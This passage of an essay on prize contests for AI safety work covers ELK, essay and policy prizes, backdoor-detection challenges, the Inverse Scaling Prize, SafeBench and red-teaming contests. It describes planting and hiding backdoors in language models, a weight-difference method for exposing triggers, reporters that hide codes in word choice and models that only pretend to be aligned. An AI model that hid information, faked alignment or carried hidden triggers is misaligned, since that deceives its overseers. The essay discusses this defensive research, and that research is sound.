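For example, ARC credits 16 individuals or teams with versions of a proposal to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the vault should help, whereas a description of what a person would believe leaves out useful information. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. Some entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the reporter to short answers and requiring those answers to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its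 answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Proposals won prizes if ARC needed this second counterexample to defeat them, and received honourable mentions if the first was enough.

Sam Marks made a more unusual proposal, to penalise reporters whose answers change suddenly when the truth has hardly changed. In an imagined series of robberies, a thief puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and a person watching the video no longer notices it. The human simulator then suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well, though this robbery is almost the same as the one before.

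ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer suddenly.

Even with these rules, the judging was uneven. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it did not plan to correct any mistakes because it lacked the time. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards for the first 30 proposals, or about $2,300 each. The other 167 averaged about $1,200. The growing list of counterexamples may explain part of the difference, and the best-prepared people may have entered early.

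ARC had only two researchers at the time, Christiano and Mark Xu. If they had split the proposals evenly and spent two hours on each one, judging would have taken each of them about five weeks. But Karnofsky believed the contest existed mainly to find people ARC might hire. If so, reading proposals was partly a way of assessing candidates, and even an unoriginal proposal could reveal someone who thought well about the problem.

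The contest is also relevant to whether people need an enjoyable problem to take part. Karnofsky warned that it was not fun in the way Minecraft is, and he expected most people to spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. He later estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on it. His proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not accept a prize because he sat on ARC's board. If other entrants spent 20 hours on each proposal, the average payment of about $1,400 came to about $70 an hour.

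ARC still received about twice as many entries in six weeks as the AI Alignment Prize had in four rounds. Over a quarter of ARC's entries earned a prize or an honourable mention, which is some evidence against Slepnev's guess that more money mainly attracts bad entries. But the field had also grown since 2018, ARC had a clearer task, and some entrants may have hoped for a job, so it is impossible to say how much the money contributed.

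### Choosing the judges

The AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy supported with a $75,000 grant, covered the shutdown problem and goal misgeneralisation, which are harder to turn into a game with clear moves. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it act badly in new situations.

A critic who worked in a research lab objected to the choice of judges. The critic guessed that more than 60% of their colleagues would think poorly of the field if they saw the panel. They might conclude that the people worried about alignment had money but didn't understand machine learning, or that alignment researchers looked down on universities and peer review. The contest could therefore put off the kind of people it was meant to attract.

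The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a varied panel would be better, other things being equal. But they thought nobody had yet defined goal misgeneralisation or the shutdown problem well enough to grade entries numerically. Until someone does, entrants have to infer from the judges' names what kind of answer might win, so the choice of panel matters more than in a contest scored by a test.

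### Trying to change a funder's mind

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy took up the idea behind the FTX Future Fund's cancelled Worldview Prize and launched a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners. The prizes totaled $225,000, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

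Most of the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges. Chris Leong, a reader, asked how much the winning entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that the entries had not changed even the judges' opinions "a ton". He said it was natural for the winners to be sceptical, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the judges' beliefs.

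Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, reminded him that the original call had listed several ways an essay could be useful. It could change a judge's best estimate, change how uncertain the judge was, clarify a concept or identify a point on which a disagreement depended. Ben Moshe asked whether any entry had done one of these. The announcement of the winners gives no examples. FTX had tied its largest prizes to specific changes in probability, which would have required the judges to report a number.

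An argument can be valuable without changing anyone's mind, since a funder that examines a good objection and rejects it has better grounds for its view. But outsiders can learn from the rejection only if they know the judges' reasons. Mowshowitz, writing about a contest run by others, complained that nobody could tell which points the judges had found useful, which had only clarified a disagreement and which they had dismissed. He expected most of the authors' and judges' effort to be wasted.

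One of the top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors who expected AI to soon make everyone rich or kill everyone would have less reason to save, so interest rates would rise. Rates had not risen accordingly, so either investors were wrong or transformative AI was not close.

Several readers were surprised that this essay won. Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that investors did not expect transformative AI. Matthew Barnett liked that the authors had tested a precise prediction, but argued that good news about AI could lower interest rates by making people more eager to invest. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, defended the essay, arguing that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their opinion is at least some evidence. Mowshowitz regretted not entering the contest with the rebuttal he had published when the essay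 first appeared.

Another winner, Alex Bates, divided the route to an AI catastrophe into stages and combined forecasters' estimates for each one. Jaime Sevilla objected that this treated a person's answers about different stages as unrelated. Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and one forecaster gives each stage a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. Their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If an analyst pairs their answers at random, ignoring who gave which, the average falls to 25%. Sevilla would have combined the forecasters' overall estimates instead.

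These objections do not show that the panel chose badly, since a flawed essay can still contain the best new idea. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. Entrants also found it hard to guess the panel's priorities. Sanders had expected equal numbers of prizes for essays on risk and on timing, but by his count five of the six winners wrote about risk. The rules had not promised an equal split, though he would have liked to know in advance.

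### Paying for persuasion

The 2022 AI Safety Arguments Competition instead offered prizes for short, convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, including single sentences, to help persuade people outside the field.

When the call appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that it rewarded arguments for being convincing instead of true and paid for only one side of the debate. The reader accepted that the contest might be worth running and did not want the forum to ban it, but argued that people should complain about such projects so that nobody starts them lightly. The moderators then took the post off the front page, where their policy is to favour explanation over persuasion.

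One of the organisers replied that they would reject misleading arguments and wanted ones that were both sound and persuasive. They planned to check every submission and use the results in public outreach, not to settle a debate among people who already knew the subject. Another defender pointed out that political movements choose persuasive wording all the time, usually in private.

Checking for false statements addresses only part of the complaint. If there are ten sound considerations about AI risk, five on each side, an organiser could publish only the five alarming ones and give the audience a distorted picture without stating anything false. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how confident the organisers are in their conclusion and how easily the audience can hear the other side.

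Several readers suggested ways to keep the contest honest. One wanted half the money to go to arguments against worrying about AI, but another thought it would be foolish to pay for the other side's rhetoric. Another suggestion was to reward refutations of the submitted arguments. The most interesting proposal was to judge arguments by testing how well listeners could afterwards reproduce the reasoning of people concerned about AI. A slogan that frightened listeners without teaching them anything would score badly. The test would be more work to run than a survey of opinions, and an argument might still lose listeners before they had understood it.

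### Advice for officials

Even a wise policy essay is useless if no official reads it. In February 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, launched a contest for advice that officials could use immediately. Its organiser pictured a reader with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

The contest received 5 forecasts and 29 policy submissions, and the organiser put them all on a public dashboard. The judges had worked in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the United States. The organiser also promised to help the writers of the best pieces get their advice to decision-makers and to organisations that might want to hire policy advisers. That introduction could be worth more than a modest cash prize to someone hoping to work in government.

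According to the organiser, most AI safety policy papers review the technical risks, then offer general suggestions that avoid the hardest questions about implementation. Officials rarely read them. The organiser recommends giving decision-makers a finished product instead, such as a draft law or a brief like the ones their own staff write, because ideas often lose their meaning or priority as they pass between teams.

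This advice comes from the organiser's experience in policy, and the contest has not yet tested it. Judges with government experience can tell whether a brief looks usable, which partly answers Delaney's worry that policy ideas are too hard to judge, but they can't tell whether a usable policy would work. A stronger test would be to follow the 29 submissions and record which an official read, adopted or rejected, and why.

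The organiser also intended the contest as training. Many people who finish introductory courses on AI policy, including some with long careers in diplomacy or defence, don't know what to do next. A contest lets them try the work before they apply for a fellowship.

### Prizes for finished work

A retroactive prize avoids several of these difficulties. Harms's corrigibility awards of $27,000 and $48,000 went to existing research, so nobody had to write an entry that might earn nothing. A judge can also wait to see how other researchers respond to a paper before deciding how good it is.

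The judge still has to find and read the work. If authors don't apply, a judge may overlook an obscure paper or reward friends whose work is already familiar. A reader of the AI Alignment Prize suggested accepting nominations, which would let other people do some of the searching and save modest authors from promoting themselves.

Other funders have added retroactive awards to ordinary contests. Before the ELK deadline, ARC gave $11,000 to four people for proposals they had already made. Without such payments, people who shared their ideas before a contest would do worse than those who withheld them. Schukraft also announced a $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and forecasters had debated risks to humanity. The award could not have influenced the tournament, which had finished five months before the Worldviews Contest began. Open Philanthropy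 had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, so the much smaller award was mainly a public sign of approval.

A retroactive prize influences only people who expect it, and even they may find the prospect too small to change their plans. Consider a researcher choosing a six-month project. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a fund will still be giving prizes when the project is finished, and a 10% chance of winning $10,000 if it is. The prospect is worth

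0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500

A firm promise to continue would double this to $1,000, which is still very little for half a year's work. A retroactive prize this small has to rely on prestige or sway a choice between projects that the researcher already finds about equally attractive. One reader of the AI Alignment Prize thought prizes could perhaps become large and regular enough for a productive researcher to live on, but no AI safety fund has come close.

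Another reader thought Slepnev and his colleagues had judged their contest too soon. The reader expected established researchers to win the early rounds, because they already have work to submit. Others may need more than a year to notice that the money keeps coming, learn the necessary skills and produce something good. The reader wanted funders to commit at the start to giving prizes for a substantial time, but admitted that this would require a lot of money and trust.

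At least one such person had missed the fourth deadline of the AI Alignment Prize and was preparing a submission for a fifth round when the organisers announced that there would not be one.

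## Contests scored by a test: benchmarks, detection tasks and red-teaming

The organisers of a test-scored contest do most of their work before anyone enters. They have to choose something measurable, build the test and keep the answers secret. After that, grading each entry takes very little work.

Suppose a test costs C to build and c to run on each entry, while experts would charge j to read one. The test is cheaper than the experts once the number of entries passes

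n = C/(j − c)

Judging the 135 essays in the earlier example cost about $350 per essay. If a test costs $50,000 to build and $10 per entry to run, it costs the same as judging by hand at about 147 entries. With 40 entries, reading them would cost less, unless the organisers could use the test again the next year.

### Building the test

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 offered $50,000 for better ways to find backdoors in neural networks. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 8,000 networks for it, totalling more than 60 gigabytes (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). The networks classified images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. For the main task, the organisers hid backdoors in half of 3,000 networks. Entrants received some of these networks labelled as clean or backdoored, and had to identify the backdoored ones among the rest.

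The organisers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Measure | Organisers' best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect which networks have backdoors | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Predict the output a backdoor produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
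| Locate the trigger within the image | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Hide backdoors from standard detectors (lower is better) | Highest AUROC of three detectors | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round: detect one team's well-hidden backdoors | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

People still had to do some of the judging. The rules banned entrants from training extra backdoored networks, because this would have favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers relied on entrants' honesty during the contest, then read the winners' code to check that they had complied. After the 2023 edition, Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organisers were verifying the provisional winners and grading the red-teaming track by hand.

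The challenge attracted few teams. CodaLab, which hosted the contest, lists 175 registered participants for the main task in 2022 (*Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, 2023). But *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18 teams competed in it, and only five in the tasks of identifying what a backdoor did. For the 2023 edition, which used language models and had a $30,000 purse, CodaLab lists between 128 and 188 registrants for each of three tracks, but at most 26 teams took part in the search for triggers.

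### Quick feedback and public rankings

In a contest scored by a test, entrants can see how well they are doing while they still have time to improve. A program can grade a new attempt every day and rank everyone publicly, whereas entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had to wait for an organiser to read their drafts.

However, entrants can use a public ranking to find answers that score well by luck. Suppose the test asks which of 100 networks have backdoors, and half of them do. Someone who guesses at random gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If they submit 100 sets of guesses, the best will get about 62 or 63 right. With only five sets, the best will get about 56. On new networks, their guesses would again get 50 right on average.

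Organisers therefore limit the number of attempts and hold back some of the data for the final ranking. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) allowed up to five submissions a day in its first phase, and the public ranking from that phase did not count towards the prizes.

The European Space Agency held a similar contest in 2025. Kotowski and his colleagues prepared 45 models for it that forecast readings from a spacecraft. Each model contained one backdoor, and entrants had to reconstruct its trigger, a short pattern in the readings. The public ranking used 15 of the triggers and the final ranking used the other 30. Teams could submit three times a day but could choose at most two submissions for the final assessment.

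The purse was only $1,000, yet 217 teams took part, 12 times as many as in the main track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, for a fiftieth of the money. In the standard contest model, that many teams would enter for $1,000 only if entering cost each of them about two cents, so something other than the money must have attracted them.

The platform is probably part of the explanation. The agency ran its contest on Kaggle, a website where many data scientists compete regularly, and Kaggle promoted it as a "Community Spotlight" competition. Getting started was also easy, because the main data file was only 28 megabytes and the organisers released working code for a basic solution after a month. We can't tell from either contest how much each of these advantages mattered.

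The contest also produced less than the number of teams would suggest. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, so lower was better. An entry of all zeros scored 0.173, the organisers' solution 0.150 and the winner 0.044. Half of the teams beat the all-zeros score and about a third beat the organisers' solution, but Kotowski and colleagues attribute this largely to one contestant who had published his code for others to reuse. Only 14 teams improved on that code.

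Most of the progress came in the first month of the three-month contest, but the best entries arrived in the last few days, and new teams kept joining throughout. A funder that wants one good method might therefore get most of the benefit from a shorter contest, though a funder that wants people to learn about backdoors has reason to run a longer one.

The teams made 1,520 submissions, which judges would have struggled to assess. Reading each for an hour would have taken one person 38 working weeks.

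### High scores that miss the purpose

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, one team hid backdoors so well that the best of three standard detectors scored 52.6%, barely above chance. The organisers used that team's method to make the networks for the final round, and two teams then used new detectors to detect the backdoors perfectly.

The near-perfect detection scores have a similar limitation. Entrants could learn from hundreds of labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks. Someone checking a model from an unknown source has no such examples.

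*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applied a linear classifier, one of the simplest tools in machine learning, to the weights of networks from this contest and from TrojAI, a US government programme. If such a simple method works, it may be detecting traces of how the organisers trained the networks, and it could fail on backdoors made differently. TrojAI ran 27 detection and repair tasks over four years. Its evaluators later investigated whether the leading detectors were too specialised, the first research question listed in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

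The winner of the space agency's contest said he had assumed that the organisers designed the triggers by hand and chose simple, conspicuous shapes, so he started his search with steps, lines and waves. This was a sensible way to win, but a real attacker might choose an irregular pattern.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge shows how the choice of measure can make a problem look almost solved. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, each of which made it produce a particular output. They gave entrants the outputs and asked for the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding inputs that produced the right outputs, but only 0.167 for recovering the planted triggers. Many inputs could produce the same output, so entrants could do well on the first measure without finding the planted triggers.

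### Testing whether a tool helps people

Some organisers measure what they care about more directly, but get slower feedback. The 2024 interpretability competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, asked for tools that help people find backdoors in an image classifier. The organisers had already planted 12 backdoors and tested nine existing tools on them. With the best tool, people identified the trigger 49% of the time.

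MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, offered $4,000 and co-authorship of the final report to whoever most improved on this. Each entry had to include ten machine-made pictures or captions for each backdoor. The organisers showed these to 100 contractors, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have scored 12.5%. If each contractor needed 15 minutes at $20 an hour, testing an entry cost $500. An expert would have cost less in the essay example, but this test measures whether the tool helps ordinary users instead of whether a judge expects it to.

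Four entries succeeded, and one, from Jieun Yun and colleagues, set a new record. It used an image generator to produce pictures of the suspected trigger. The team modified one of the nine tools from the earlier study, so it used the published benchmark as a source of methods as well as a target score.

The classifier also contained four secret backdoors, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Each backdoor had a $1,000 prize, shared among everyone who identified it. Two of the five entrants found all four.

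Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, point out that the losing entries had advantages that the score did not measure. One tool produced the most realistic images, and another could test how strongly the classifier responded to any concept a user could name. No tool was best in every respect, and the earlier study had found that combining tools usually worked better than using one. Triggers based on an image's style, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard to identify. Offering several entrants a place in the report was useful because a single ranking would have hidden these details.

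### When entrants write the test

The Inverse Scaling Prize paid entrants to design tests that AI models would fail. Language models generally improve as developers give them more computing power and data. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger models did worse, because these might reveal faults in how developers train models.

An entry consisted of at least 300 questions with correct answers, an explanation of why the task mattered, and evidence from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For multiple-choice tasks, the organisers calculated the loss, a measure of error, from the probabilities that a model gave to the options:

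loss = −ln(probability of the right answer / total probability of all the options)

If a small model gives the right answer 60% of the total probability, its loss is 0.51. If a larger model gives it 30%, the loss rises to 1.20, and the task shows inverse scaling. The organisers averaged the loss over all the questions and compared models, the largest of which had used about 100,000 times as much computing power in training as the smallest.

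*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers guarded against two ways of cheating the measure. An entrant could choose questions that exposed a quirk of GPT-3, so the organisers also tested private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. An entrant could also mark wrong answers as correct, which would almost guarantee that better models scored worse, so the organisers paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task. These people agreed with the entrant's answers at least 98% of the time.

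The purse was $250,000, with a $100,000 grand prize, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The first round attracted 50 entries and produced four winners (8%). Entrants then received results and reviewers' comments, and could improve their work for the second round, which attracted 49 entries and produced seven more winners (14%). The feedback may have helped raise the success rate, but later entrants could also learn from the first winners.

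All 11 winners received third prizes, one more than planned. No task met the criteria for a second or grand prize, so the organisers paid $55,000, or 22% of the purse. The criteria covered the importance of a task as well as the strength of the trend, so the contest still needed judges even though it had a measurable score.

The winning tasks were easy for people. In one, models had to finish a familiar quotation with a different ending, and larger models tended to give the memorized ending instead. In another, the question redefined a symbol, such as by setting π to 462, and larger models were more likely to keep using the usual meaning.

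Many of the trends did not hold for larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 tasks and found that on six of them, performance fell and then recovered as models grew. When the prompt included one worked example, all 11 trends became flat or U-shaped. On one winning task, however, models improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

These reversals weaken the idea that the contest had found permanent faults in language models. They also show that researchers can't safely predict a large model's behaviour by extending a trend from smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extended the earlier findings to a different kind of scaling, using tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer.

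### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also offered $250,000 for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Schmidt Sciences funded the competition, SafeBench, which was open from March 2024 to February 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions, about as many as the Inverse Scaling Prize received. But SafeBench promised fixed awards to the best entries, so it paid out the full amount, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

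Judges chose the winners by how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easily people could run it. The three top prizes went to:

- Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity exercises
- AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents stay on task when they read untrustworthy material
- BackdoorLLM, which compares backdoors in language models

One of the second prizes went to Poser, a collection of 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is consistently aligned and the other only pretends to be. Researchers have to tell the two apart by examining their internals. The other second-prize winners tested models' knowledge of their own situation, understanding of laboratory protocols, ability to exploit flaws in web applications and resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

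By the time the center announced the results in April 2025, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to test leading models. This suggests the judges recognised useful work, but the award can't have caused that use. AgentDojo was also well known before it won. Its co-developer, Invariant Labs, had released it in 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. SafeBench worked much like a retroactive prize for these projects. It may have encouraged other people to build benchmarks or finish them sooner, but we can't tell how many from the list of winners.

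### Red-teaming contests

In a red-teaming contest, people try to make a model break its rules, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before someone exploits them. The organisers usually count successful attempts and have human judges decide disputed cases.

| Contest | Money | Participation | Money per participant or entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 2024 | $40,000 in prizes | 631 people | $63 per person |
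| Anthropic, 2025 | $55,000 paid | 339 people | $162 per person |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $500,000 offered | over 600 submissions | up to $830 per submission |
| Amazon, 2025 | $700,000 in prizes and $2.5 million in sponsorship | 10 university teams | $320,000 per team |

Anthropic divided its $55,000 among four people and used the attempts to look for weaknesses in new safeguards for its model Claude. Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, on the safety of AI systems that write software, was closer to a grant programme because each team received $250,000 before the contest began. Attackers then competed against defenders for the prizes.

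In OpenAI's Kaggle contest, contestants looked for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The contestant ndurner recalled in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that organisers and judges from leading AI companies volunteered their time. OpenAI planned to publish an evaluation dataset based on the confirmed findings. The contest had many submissions and no automatic score for ranking them, so it lacked the main advantage of a test.

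Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs such contests regularly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 contests and more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024, an average of a little over $50,000 per contest, though the purses varied widely. The purse for a 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute grew to $170,000, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Gray Swan (2025).

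That contest spread its money over many small awards. Its rules offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, $5,000 in all, and $300 bonuses for being the first to break a model in every way listed for a given stage. Five people tied at the top of Gray Swan's final ranking with 924 successes each, so speed decided their order. The person in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, because the ranking was only one source of prizes. The top ten together received about $54,000, a little under a third of the purse.

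Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, with a $300,000 purse, was its largest so far. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it and that new tasks appeared every week. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the desire to test leading models, because the models are more robust and the tasks more technical. The company's online community still had about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thought it would have shrunk without a lot of work to keep people interested. Gray Swan now offers training certificates and runs beginners' challenges between contests.

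Nevertheless, 4,508 people took part in a contest the following month, seven times as many as in 2024. About a quarter of them (1,179) succeeded at least once. This fits Fredrikson's account if many of the newcomers were beginners, and it suggests that a small group still finds most of the weaknesses.

Red-teaming contests produce data that is useful even when the winners' methods stop working. Gray Swan uses contest attempts to build benchmarks, and it keeps the questions private so that they don't enter models' training data. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies to analyse a contest with over 400 participants, 13 models and more than 250,000 attempts, a larger sample than most judged contests could supply.

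### What a high score says about the entrant

AI systems can now do much of the work of red-teaming. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and tested it on a copy of an earlier public red-teaming contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

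OpenAI made this comparison itself, and GPT-Red had unusual advantages. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest comparable training runs, and had it practise against models that were learning to resist its attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so contestants can't use it, but they can use other AI systems to write code, try variations and analyse results. This makes a high score harder to interpret.

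AI tools can increase the number of good entries in a contest while making it a much poorer way to identify skilled people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entrants are experts, and without AI tools 80% of the experts and 5% of the others reach a certain score. That makes 80 experts and 45 others, so 64% of the high scorers are experts. If AI tools raise the success rates to 90% and 60%, there are 90 experts and 540 others among the high scorers. That is about five times as many high scorers, but only 14% of them are experts.

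If a funder wants a working backdoor detector, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it, but the funder need not offer a prize for one that an AI system can write from a short prompt. Organisers can check this before launch by giving the task to the best AI system they can get, publishing its score and paying only for improvements on that score. They would have to repeat the check during a long contest, since a better system might appear before the deadline.

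AI assistance also increases the risk of lucky scores, because entrants can produce a hundred variations of a submission as easily as five. Limits on daily submissions help only if people don't open extra accounts, so it becomes more important to base the final ranking on hidden data.

A ban on AI tools would be hard to enforce. The Trojan Detection Challenge's organizers could check for forbidden training by reading the winners' code, but code doesn't reliably reveal whether a person wrote it. Gray Swan's more practical rules require a person to direct each AI agent in the contest and bar anyone who leaves an agent to misbehave unsupervised.

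A funder looking for researchers can shortlist entrants by score and then talk to them. Fifteen teams from OpenAI's contest presented their findings after it ended. Questioning 15 teams for 20 minutes each would take five hours, far less time than reading 600 submissions, and would show who could explain why their method worked and what they had tried first.

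## Puzzle contests designed to attract participants

Something other than money must have attracted people to the European Space Agency's $1,000 contest. If an enjoyable problem can do that, a funder could save most of the cost of a large prize by designing the task more carefully.

### The argument for engagement

The claim that a small, enjoyable contest draws more people than a large purse combines Delaney's and Austin's views and goes further than either. Delaney favours fun problems for the publicity they bring, but is also open to a huge purse. Austin, in the reply to Delaney, puts recruitment, easy entry and fast feedback ahead of money, but says nothing about enjoyment. Austin also mentions expressions of interest, which would let people learn whether an idea is promising before they spend weeks on it.

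In the standard contest model, everyone who might enter already knows about the contest, so the model can't represent the search for entrants. Suppose an organiser pays staff $10,000 to contact 500 suitable people, and 5% of them enter. That adds 25 entrants at $400 each. If the contest already had 25 entrants and a purse of $50,000, doubling the number of entrants by raising the purse alone would take another $150,000 under the model.

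Austin gives no figures to support the comparison between Astral Codex Ten's book review contest and Open Philanthropy's better-paid contests, which also differed in ways other than prize money. A book reviewer can choose a subject they already love and may reach the blog's large audience, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted new causes to fund or criticism of existing ideas. Open Philanthropy may also have done better than Austin suggests, since *Pulling on AI safety with money* seems to praise one of its contests for attracting many good submissions. Austin has also become less keen on essay prizes in general, even though a book review contest is a kind of essay contest.

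### A neural network built by hand

Jane Street's puzzles are a better test of the argument, because the firm tries to make them enjoyable. In February 2025 it published a neural network in a single file and asked people to work out what it did. In a short note, the firm joked that someone had found the network under a burial mound. It gave one example, in which the input "vegetable dog" produced the output 0, and suggested starting with the last two layers. The note did not mention a prize.

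Jane Street gave solvers every weight in the network so that they would have to use mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's internal parts what procedure it follows. Many puzzles of this kind hide the network's workings.

The usual way to find an input that produces a particular output is gradient search, in which a program calculates which small changes would bring the output closer to the target and makes them repeatedly. Jane Street designed the network to defeat this method. Its last layers compared 16 numbers calculated from the input with 16 stored numbers. For each calculated number v and stored number x, they worked out

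ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. For whole numbers, the result is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. If both are 7, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1. If v is 9 and x is 7, they are 1, −4 and 3, which add up to 0.

The network then added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the output was positive only if all 16 numbers matched. An input that matched 15 of them produced 0, the same as an input that matched none, so gradients could not guide a search toward the right input.

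Jane Street describes how Alex, a final-year university student, solved the puzzle. He heard about it from a roommate who had given up after two nights. He quickly noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which ordinary training would not produce, so somebody must have built the network by hand.

Once Alex understood the network's final comparison, he tried to use software to find an input that would pass it. He converted the network into a set of mathematical constraints and simplified them by merging neurons that only passed a number along. This reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the program still did not finish. He then worked out the largest value each neuron could take and switched to a solver for true-or-false constraints. That solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but got no further.

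Alex made progress by considering how the puzzle's designer might have blocked this kind of search. One way would be to use a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The widths of the network's layers also repeated in 32 identical cycles, as one would expect from many common hash functions. Alex ran sample texts through the network and compared the results with several hash functions until he found that MD5 matched.

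The 16 stored numbers were therefore the MD5 hash of the answer. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, far too many for anyone to find a match by trying random inputs. But the designer had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words with a space between them. A list of 10,000 words gives only 100 million pairs, which a computer can check easily. Alex had already tried such a list without success, but he later found the answer with a longer one.

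In between, Alex lost two days to a bug in the network, which gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He traced the error to the first seven layers, hoping it was a deliberate route to the solution, then wrote to Jane Street and learned that the designer had not intended it.

The design probably helped keep Alex interested. He could start within minutes, and he found something surprising when he first looked at the last layer. He could test each idea immediately on his own computer, and he would know he had the answer when the output changed from 0 to 1. When he got stuck, someone answered his email. This is close to what Austin recommends, though Alex also had free time as a student in his last winter at university.

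Jane Street chose to write about someone who solved its puzzle, but his roommate had the same file and gave up, and nobody knows how many others did. The firm had not been sure that anyone could solve the puzzle and says it got the difficulty right mostly by luck. A funder that copies the format might easily produce a puzzle that everyone solves in an evening or that nobody solves.

### Four models with hidden triggers

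The $50,000 contest that Delaney cites followed in February 2026. Entrants received four models containing backdoors, a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters and three large models with 671 billion each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by an entrant, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train the backdoors in the large models. If renting a chip cost $2.50 an hour, this training would have cost as much as the $50,000 purse.

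Each large model takes up more than 600 gigabytes, and few people could run one at home, so the organisers gave entrants free access to send the large models prompts and inspect some of their internal activity. They also published the weights. The free service was slow, limited each person's daily use, and stopped working for one model near the end. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is by an astrophysicist who had heard about the contest on Patel's podcast. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros on rented computers, mostly on the last day, but still had a lot of fun.

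Jane Street announced the results on 12 May, and *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) summarises them. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger, three fully worked out the first large model, and nobody identified the backdoors in the other two.

Entrants solved the warm-up with a method that they discussed openly. They recognised the model as an altered version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones shows what the organisers changed, and entrants could then exaggerate the change:

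W(α) = W(original) + α × (W(warm-up) − W(original))

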